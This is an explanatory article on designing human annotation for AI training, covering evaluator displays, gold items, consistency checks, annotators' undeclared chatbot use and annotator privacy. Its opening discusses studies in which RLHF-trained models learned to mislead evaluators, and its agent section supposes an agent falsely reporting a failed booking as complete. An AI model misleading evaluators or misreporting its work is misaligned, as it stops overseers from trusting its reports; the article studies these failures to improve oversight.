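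The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would finish about a fifth of that in three minutes. Evaluators could search for the relevant passage, but in practice they saw only part of the evidence, much like the annotator with the incomplete log.

A later analysis casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that the reward models in the story task were never given the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The model being trained was given only the beginning of each story. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, it judged that 88.6% of those in the training set didn't contain enough information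 to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly more often, and could mainly learn to be more persuasive.

The three researchers then repeated the training for the version with general preferences. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could handle the length, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but it stayed close to chance when they made the other two changes without providing the full story.

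They didn't repeat the human evaluations or the other two experiments, although they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but think the original study greatly overstates the effect. They say the original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, because human evaluators often work with limited information too.

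The criticism seems right about standard RLHF, since a competent developer would give the reward model the text it needs. The human results still hold, because people did accept more wrong answers from these particular models. The repeat experiment also supports showing evaluators the evidence, because training made the answers more accurate when the reward model could see the story. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people much less often.

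### How much of an agent's work to show

These problems are especially relevant to AI agents, because the final message is a small part of what an agent does. Suppose an agent reports that it has booked a flight, but the airline's payment system returned an error. An annotator who sees only the final message will mark the task as complete. Training the next version of the agent on such labels rewards it for reporting success even when the task failed.

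Each addition to the display solves one problem but creates another. *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on checking the work of web-browsing agents, describes weaknesses in three common displays: a summary of the agent's reasoning, links to its sources, and the full log.

| Added to the final answer | What it lets an annotator check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of the agent's reasoning | Whether the approach sounds sensible | The annotator can confirm it only by going back to what the agent did |
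| Links to sources | Whether a source supports the answer | The page may open without the filters or sorting the agent had applied |
| Actions and tool results | Whether a step happened and what came of it | Failed attempts and repeated clicks bury the important steps |
| The agent's full reasoning | Why it chose a step | A good explanation may make a bad action look acceptable |

Showing annotators everything doesn't ensure that they find the errors. In the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who reviewed long lists of an agent's steps missed errors and felt overwhelmed. The researchers then tried a design that let people move from a higher-level description of the task into the details. According to the summary of this work in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), the interface meant to help people find errors increased their confidence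 more than their accuracy. A team testing a new display should therefore count how many planted errors people find rather than ask them whether the display helps.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* also cites interviews with 17 developers, who described checking agents by sampling a few steps and relying on rules of thumb. Sampling often misses rare errors. If one step in a 40-step log contains the decisive error, an annotator who opens eight steps at random has a 20% chance of seeing it.

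Putting the steps that settle the question first helps annotators. For the flight, these are the payment system's response and the confirmation page, if there is one. The full log should stay one click away, since software that picks out the important steps can miss some. Potato has a display that shows the agent's reasoning, function calls and final answer in three panes side by side. This makes it easier to compare what the agent reported with what it did, although an annotator still has to open the right call. The time limit also has to be long enough for annotators to read what is displayed. Forty steps at 30 seconds each take 20 minutes, and an annotator with five minutes will rely on the final answer.

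Whether to show the agent's reasoning depends on the question annotators are asked. An annotator deciding whether the agent booked a flight doesn't need it, and a confident explanation could distract from a missing confirmation. The reasoning is essential for judging whether the agent knew about an error when it reported success. Even then, the reasoning is text the agent produced, and the tool results are better evidence of what happened.

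### Deciding what goes on the screen

A team should hide what shouldn't affect the judgment and show what the judgment is about. It can apply this to any stored fact with two questions:

1. If this fact changed and everything else stayed the same, should the label change? If not, hide the fact.
2. Could two items that deserve different labels look the same on this screen? If so, show whatever distinguishes them.

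The name of the source model fails the first test in almost every comparison of quality, because an answer's quality doesn't depend on which model wrote it. The CUDA log fails the second, because annotators who can't see it can't tell a failed attempt from no attempt. The results of both tests depend on what the annotator has to judge, so a project with several questions may need several screens.

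| Question | Show | Hide |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer is more useful? | The prompt, any context the user gave, both answers | Model names, earlier votes, sampling settings |
| Did the agent finish the task? | The request, the tool results, the final state of the booking or file | The agent's name, other annotators' verdicts |
| Did the agent report its work honestly? | Its final message and the full log | The agent's name, other annotators' verdicts |
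| Were the agent's decisions sensible? | What it knew at each step and what it did | How things turned out, until the annotator has answered |

Annotators need some information that could also bias them. A tool call may be necessary evidence but contain the model's name, which the team can replace with a neutral code. A source's address may reveal a well-known publisher but be the only way to check a quotation. In that case, the annotator can judge the answer and lock in that judgment before opening the source and answering a separate question about whether the quotation is accurate.

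## Hidden tests and stored records about annotators

Teams also use hidden tests to check annotators' work. A gold item has a known answer and is mixed in unmarked with the ordinary items, so it tests whether annotators are reading and whether they can do the task. A platform can warn annotators who get too many gold items wrong, stop sending them work or discard their labels. An attention check is simpler, such as an instruction inside a question to pick the third option, and tests only whether someone is reading.

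Teams usually find gold items by having several experts label a small sample and keeping the items they all agree on. These items tend to be easier than the rest, so scores on them overstate the accuracy of ordinary labels. Very easy items detect only annotators who click at random. A good set also includes items that test for the most damaging mistakes, such as approving a threat that contains no rude words.

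Gold items must look like the other items. They should appear at random points in a session, because a test at the start can't detect someone who stops trying later, and there should be enough of them that no annotator sees the same one twice. They can also affect the labels they are meant to check. Suppose 2% of comments are harmful, but half of the gold items are, because the team wants to test both answers. If every tenth item is gold, 6.8% of the comments that annotators see are harmful (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50%), more than three times the real share. How common a category is can change how readily people apply it, so Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) allowed for this kind of problem when they drew the sample for *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*.

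### How little a few gold items tell

Suppose an annotator is right 70% of the time and has to get at least four of five gold items right. The chance of exactly four is 0.36 (5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3) and the chance of five is 0.17 (0.7⁵), so this person passes 53% of the time. The table applies the same 80% pass mark to longer tests.

| Annotator's accuracy | Passes with 5 gold items | With 20 | With 50 |
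|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing on yes/no items) | 19% | 0.6% | Almost never |
| 70% | 53% | 24% | 8% |
| 90% | 92% | 96% | 99% |

If one item in ten is gold, the platform gets 20 results from an annotator who labels 200 items, but only five from one who labels 50. Short jobs therefore can't support confident decisions about individuals. Pooling the results of 100 annotators who each label 50 items gives 500 answers, enough to estimate the group's accuracy on those gold items to within about four percentage points if the answers are independent.

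Mistakes in the answer key can make reliable annotators fail the test. If one of the five gold answers is wrong, a 90% accurate annotator will usually be marked wrong on that item, and their chance of passing drops from 92% to 69%. When many reliable annotators miss the same gold item, the team should check the item before penalising anyone.

Annotators may also miss a hidden test because the item is ambiguous. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 US crowdworkers labelled texts that other people had already labelled. Disagreement, measured as the chance that two randomly drawn labels differ (Gini impurity), was 10 percentage points higher for texts that had divided the earlier annotators than for texts on which they had been unanimous. Missing the expected answer on a text that divides annotators is therefore weak evidence of carelessness. The crowdworkers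 were partly at fault, though, since they agreed with the study's other annotators less than language models did, on both easier and harder tasks.

### When the designer's view becomes the right answer

A gold item on a question of taste tests whether annotators agree with the person who wrote the answer key. Suppose a team marks the short sourdough answer as correct because it likes brevity, and its other gold items reflect the same preference. Four fifths of the annotators share this taste and match the key 90% of the time. The rest prefer caution and match it 60% of the time. If annotators must match the key on at least four of five gold items, 92% of the first group pass but only 34% of the second. The cautious group shrinks from 20% of the workforce to about 8%, even though everyone worked carefully. Agreement among the remaining annotators then rises, so the screening appears to have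 worked.

In a study by Zamaraeva and colleagues, two experienced researchers read sentences from academic papers that contained "rather than" and marked each use as annoying or legitimate, without knowing where it came from. The instructions defined "annoying" by the reader's own reaction, so no answer key could exist. Both found almost no annoying uses in papers from 2019 and about one in ten in papers from 2026, but they seldom agreed on which ones. Either reader would have failed a gold set based on the other's answers, even though both readers' labels supported the same conclusion about the papers.

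Gold items are most suitable when annotators apply someone else's policy, the role Coyne calls extension. Even then, the team should use gold items only for cases that the written policy clearly settles.

### Checks that need no right answer

The repeat check described earlier, in which an annotator gets the same item twice, needs no answer key. If ten yes/no items are repeated, someone who guesses has about a 5% chance of matching at least eight of their earlier answers, while someone who is 90% consistent has a 93% chance.

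Exact repeats miss some kinds of carelessness. For example, an annotator who always picks the left-hand answer will be perfectly consistent. Swapping the two answers on the second showing exposes the habit, because the annotator then picks the other text. The same method works with any change that shouldn't affect the label, such as a light paraphrase or a different user name. Teams have to choose paraphrases carefully, since a small change in wording can alter the tone annotators are supposed to judge.

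An annotator who calls everything harmless passes all these tests. To catch this, the team needs pairs in which the annotator's judgement ought to change. If the user adds that the sourdough starter has pink mould on it, annotators should be less likely to favour advice to keep feeding it. A factual question can also help, such as "Which answer recommends throwing the starter away?" It has a correct reply regardless of which answer the annotator prefers.

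Consistency tests can still exclude people unfairly. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent annotators changed many verdicts on harm. It is safer to treat a failed test as a reason to review someone's work than to exclude them automatically.

### Time, edits and keystrokes

Platforms can also log how annotators work, including the time they spend on each item, changed answers, scrolling, switches to another window, pasted text and typing rhythm. For example, an annotator who submits an answer for a ten-minute recording after 20 seconds hasn't heard all of it. A 200-word explanation pasted all at once was written elsewhere, but the annotator may have drafted it in a word processor.

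Task times are most reliable for catching choices made too quickly for the annotator to have read the answers. At 250 words a minute, two answers totaling 600 words take about two and a half minutes to read, so a choice after five seconds is suspicious unless one answer is obviously broken. Above a minimum reading time, task time is a much weaker guide to quality, because it includes interruptions and because annotators can speed up long before their agreement falls, as they did in the Setswana project.

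Many researchers nevertheless rely on speed. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of these 100, 44 had noticed AI-generated answers in their data, and 28 of the 44 named unusually fast completion as a sign. Velutharambath and colleagues call fast completion a robust indicator of low effort. That is reasonable when the time is impossibly short, but not when someone is merely faster than average.

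A filter that looks only for fast workers could miss a good deal of AI use. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which observed AI use directly on Prolific, found it more often in submissions that took longer. This compares different studies, and longer studies give workers more questions to hand to a chatbot, so it doesn't show that AI slows anyone down on the same task.

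### Annotators who use AI

The first widely reported estimate of undeclared AI use dates from 2023. *Generated Data Fouls Human Datasets* reports that researchers at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne had 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, summarise medical abstracts. The researchers estimated that AI had produced between 33% and 46% of the work, according to Equity Mates' *The people paid to train AI are outsourcing their work to AI*. The study was small and ChatGPT was already good at summarising, so the figure does not measure AI use in crowd work generally.

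Sehgal and colleagues have much better evidence, from the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used the chatbot at least weekly. They matched these histories with 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026, and used a language model to identify conversations in which ChatGPT had supplied or materially contributed to an answer. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT this way at least once, but only 1% of submissions involved such help, with no detectable increase over the period. Twenty-one people, 5% of the group, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

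The 1% figure could be too low, because three quarters of these workers also used other AI services, whose records the researchers didn't have. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the group regularly used ChatGPT. Some of the assisted submissions may have come from studies that allowed AI. In more than half of all assisted submissions, AI supplied content for questions about the worker's own attitudes, preferences or evaluations, where even a good chatbot answer can't replace the person's answer.

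Rare AI use may have little effect on an average. In one simulation that Sehgal and colleagues cite, a measured effect of 0.40 standard deviations shrank to 0.36 when 10% of answers were AI-assisted. This is the result expected if the assisted answers showed no effect at all (0.9 × 0.40). On the same assumption, 1% AI-assisted answers would reduce the effect to 0.396. But a few annotators often do most of the labelling in a project. If one of them does a fifth of the labelling and uses a chatbot for all of it, at least 20% of the project's labels are AI-assisted, regardless of the platform's average.

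Evidence about the contractors who train commercial chatbots comes from journalism. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media in September, draws on internal documents and interviews with contractors on OpenAI projects. Two of them said that people had been fired for using AI. One admitted using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. The report establishes that contractors broke the rule against using AI and that companies dismissed people for it, but it doesn't give a rate. It includes only one contractor's impression that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught.

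New Scientist had reported a similar practice by early July. *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026), an Albanian account of that investigation, reports that many people paid to train the most advanced models were using chatbots such as ChatGPT for their tasks, against company rules. The two investigations make it unlikely that the problem is limited to one employer. Neither investigation supports applying Prolific's 1% to contractors, whose tasks can involve hours of writing. Sehgal and colleagues found AI use more often in longer and better-paid submissions, which gives some reason to expect a higher rate among contractors.

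Undeclared AI use also undermines gold items. On factual questions, a strong chatbot may score higher than an honest annotator, so the test can favour the annotators it is meant to catch. Repeated items have a similar weakness because a chatbot can answer them consistently. If the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related model, the developers are also paying people to return that model's preferences.

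### How well detection works

Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. But this is difficult to confirm. An internal document that Cox obtained says contractors who review others' work should not use AI detectors, because they are unreliable, and should judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. Contractors described looking for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. The document also says reviewers should not explain their suspicions, because this would make AI use easier to hide.

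Velutharambath and colleagues also report that detection software does much worse on paraphrased text and unfamiliar subjects, and conclude that nobody can yet reliably separate human from AI-assisted answers in crowdsourced writing. Human judgment of style has no established error rate in these projects either, so relying on it instead of detectors doesn't guarantee accuracy.

When AI use is rare, even a fairly good detector would flag more honest submissions than assisted ones. Suppose a detector catches 80% of assisted submissions and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 1% of 10,000 submissions are assisted, it flags 80 of them along with 495 honest ones, so 86% of its flags are wrong. If 30% are assisted, as in the early summarising studies, the share of wrong flags falls to 13%.

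Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining results from many submissions, which helps distinguish honest workers from those who use AI. With the same detector, an honest worker has a 1.6% chance of getting four or more flags in 20 submissions, while someone who uses AI on 30% of them has an 84% chance. These figures hold only if false flags occur at random, but a person whose natural style resembles a chatbot's may be falsely flagged every time.

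AI use is even harder to detect when workers click on answers instead of writing them. About half of the AI-assisted submissions on Prolific included choices, ratings or other exact answers, which leave no prose to analyse, and Prolific's optional AI detector covers only open-ended questions. Researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions for payment, about the same rate as for other submissions. In 60 cases where the study's instructions clearly prohibited AI and a payment decision was on record, every worker was paid.

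Most teams try prevention first. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 31 researchers had noticed AI use and had taken precautions in advance. About two thirds of them had warned workers, 61% had used attention checks and a third had disabled copying and pasting. Attention checks do little to stop AI use, because a chatbot given the question also reads the instruction hidden in it. The other two measures have some experimental support. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues found that asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use cut its use on a summarising task by about half, from around 30%. Even when pasting is disabled, workers can still retype an answer from a second device.

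Another approach is to make it safe for workers to disclose AI use. Nine of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use said workers had told them about it voluntarily. If a platform lets workers tick a box to declare AI help and still pays them, the team can set these answers aside, though it may pay for some it can't use. People sometimes admit AI use without any penalty or reward. Nine respondents to the researchers' own survey said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of it.

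### Which annotator gave which answer

Storing an annotator's code number with every answer makes most of these checks possible. It also lets a team see whether one person's standards change from week to week, and the models of annotator competence described earlier require it.

Reweighting also requires stored records about annotators. Suppose people over 60 give 5% of the labels but make up 25% of a product's users, and they flag 50% of comments while everyone else flags 30%. The raw rate is 31%, and weighting the two groups by their share of users gives 35%. But if only five of 100 annotators are over 60, each of their labels counts more than six times as much as anyone else's, so the estimate depends heavily on five people.

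The code number also helps show whether a model has learned the task or the habits of the people who labelled the data. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of comments about finance and sport. A strict annotator labels all the finance comments and flags 60% of them as harmful, while a lenient one labels all the sport comments and flags 20%. In truth, 40% of each are harmful. A model that calls every finance comment harmful and every sport comment harmless will match 70% of the labels, and will do about as well on a test set drawn at random from the same data. Against accurate labels, it would score 50%, worse than the 60% it would get by calling everything harmless.

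In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), Geva, Goldberg and Berant studied language-understanding datasets in which a small number of crowdworkers had written most of the questions. Models did better when the input included the writer's identifier, could often identify the most productive writers from the text alone, and often did worse on questions by people who had written none of the training data. The researchers recommended that test sets come from different annotators than training sets, which a team can arrange only if it knows who wrote each question.

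Using different annotators for the training and test data doesn't remove patterns that all the annotators share. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2023), by Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, traced some of these patterns to the instructions. Crowdworkers tended to copy the pattern of the examples in the instructions, so it was common in both the training and the test data. A test of generalisation may therefore need new instructions as well as new annotators.

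In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski and colleagues found that language models trained with annotators' age, gender and similar attributes became better at predicting individual answers to subjective questions. The models improved mostly by learning the habits of particular annotators, and learned little about how the groups differ. If only one annotator is a woman over 60 with a doctorate, that description identifies her much as her code number does. A team that tests such a model on the same annotators could mistake recognition of individuals for knowledge about groups.

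### Releasing individual answers

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz argued in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) that majority votes can under-represent the views of some annotators and social groups. They asked dataset creators to publish each annotator's answers with relevant demographic information, and to explain how they recruited annotators. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), by Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, turns these recommendations into questions for dataset creators about how they define the task, choose annotators and a platform, analyze disagreement, and later maintain the dataset.

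There is a strong scientific case for publishing annotators' individual answers, because outsiders need them to recalculate the labels under another rule. Outsiders also need the screens, instructions, item order and pass marks, since the screen design affects the labels. Publishing these carries little privacy risk, but the team has to hold back the gold answers while it is still using them.

Demographics are riskier because they can identify people. Five age bands, three genders, six ethnic groups and five levels of education make 450 combinations, so in a group of 500, many people could have a combination that no one else shares. Someone who knows that a colleague took part may be able to find that colleague's row, and with it their answers about religion or politics. A platform's worker IDs are riskier still. Lease and colleagues warned in 2013 that Mechanical Turk IDs could lead to workers'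 public Amazon profiles.

The risk grows in small groups. *PRISM* (2026), which is unrelated to the preference dataset of the same name, is a paper on recovering a language model's instructions from its internal activity. Its annotators came from a related research lab. The released data don't identify them, and the paper gives agreement figures only for the whole group. That is sensible when colleagues could guess who was who, but it prevents readers from checking whether one annotator caused most of the disagreement.

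Behaviour logs should have stricter limits than answers. Keystrokes and window switches can reveal a disability, an interruption by a child or private text pasted by mistake, and few people who reuse a dataset need the logs. Katya, the former journalist from the first section, had to agree to install monitoring software before Mercor would give her work. Consent means less when people lose the job by refusing. Sehgal and colleagues asked for records separately, in studies that people could decline. Of the 767 weekly ChatGPT users who had donated chat histories for earlier research, 425 also shared their Prolific records. Asking this way loses data, but the researchers were able to check that those who declined used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed.

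A reasonable compromise is to give each annotator a new random code for every dataset, publish individual answers with broad demographic categories, and merge any combination of categories that only a few people share. Researchers who need finer detail can apply for access under an agreement. Annotators should be able to refuse demographic questions or public release without losing the work. The team can delete raw keystroke logs after finishing its checks.

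### Working under the checks

Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* combines a survey of 160 US data workers with 15 interviews. Among workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. Some 87% said they regularly received tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for, and the report lists unclear evaluation metrics as one way workers lack control over their work. A union branch and a campaign group ran the survey, and 160 people may not represent the whole workforce. Still, the responses are direct evidence of working conditions, whose effects can easily be mistaken for a lack of effort in timing logs.

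Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces a Guardian report in which a rater of Google's AI products described pressure to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. Her job had become entirely about moderating violent and sexual material. Nobody had warned her of this or asked her to sign a consent form when she started.

Pay can add to the pressure. Mindrift, another annotation company, pays per accurately completed task instead of by the hour, according to Arends and Cleary. At $2.50 a task, someone who takes 10 minutes earns $15 an hour, while someone who takes 15 minutes to check the sources earns $10. If the company's answer key is wrong, the careful worker may earn nothing for that task. Training can also be unpaid. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that the lower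 rates Outlier advertises for initial onboarding may be zero.

These conditions give people reasons to hurry, guess or use a chatbot. The contractor who shared the termination letter told Cox that they had "just needed a little boost" and had felt no joy in the work. Another, who had felt guilty about training AI, said they sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Gold items may catch random clicking, but a saboteur can answer the obvious ones correctly and give bad answers to other items.

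Some of the remedies are simple. A team can time a few careful annotators before it sets a limit, pay for gold items and training like any other work, and publish the pass mark. Telling annotators why they are suspected of using AI is harder, because it helps people avoid detection. The platform can instead ask the annotator to label a few new items during a video call and explain the choices. A second reviewer can then decide whether to end the contract.
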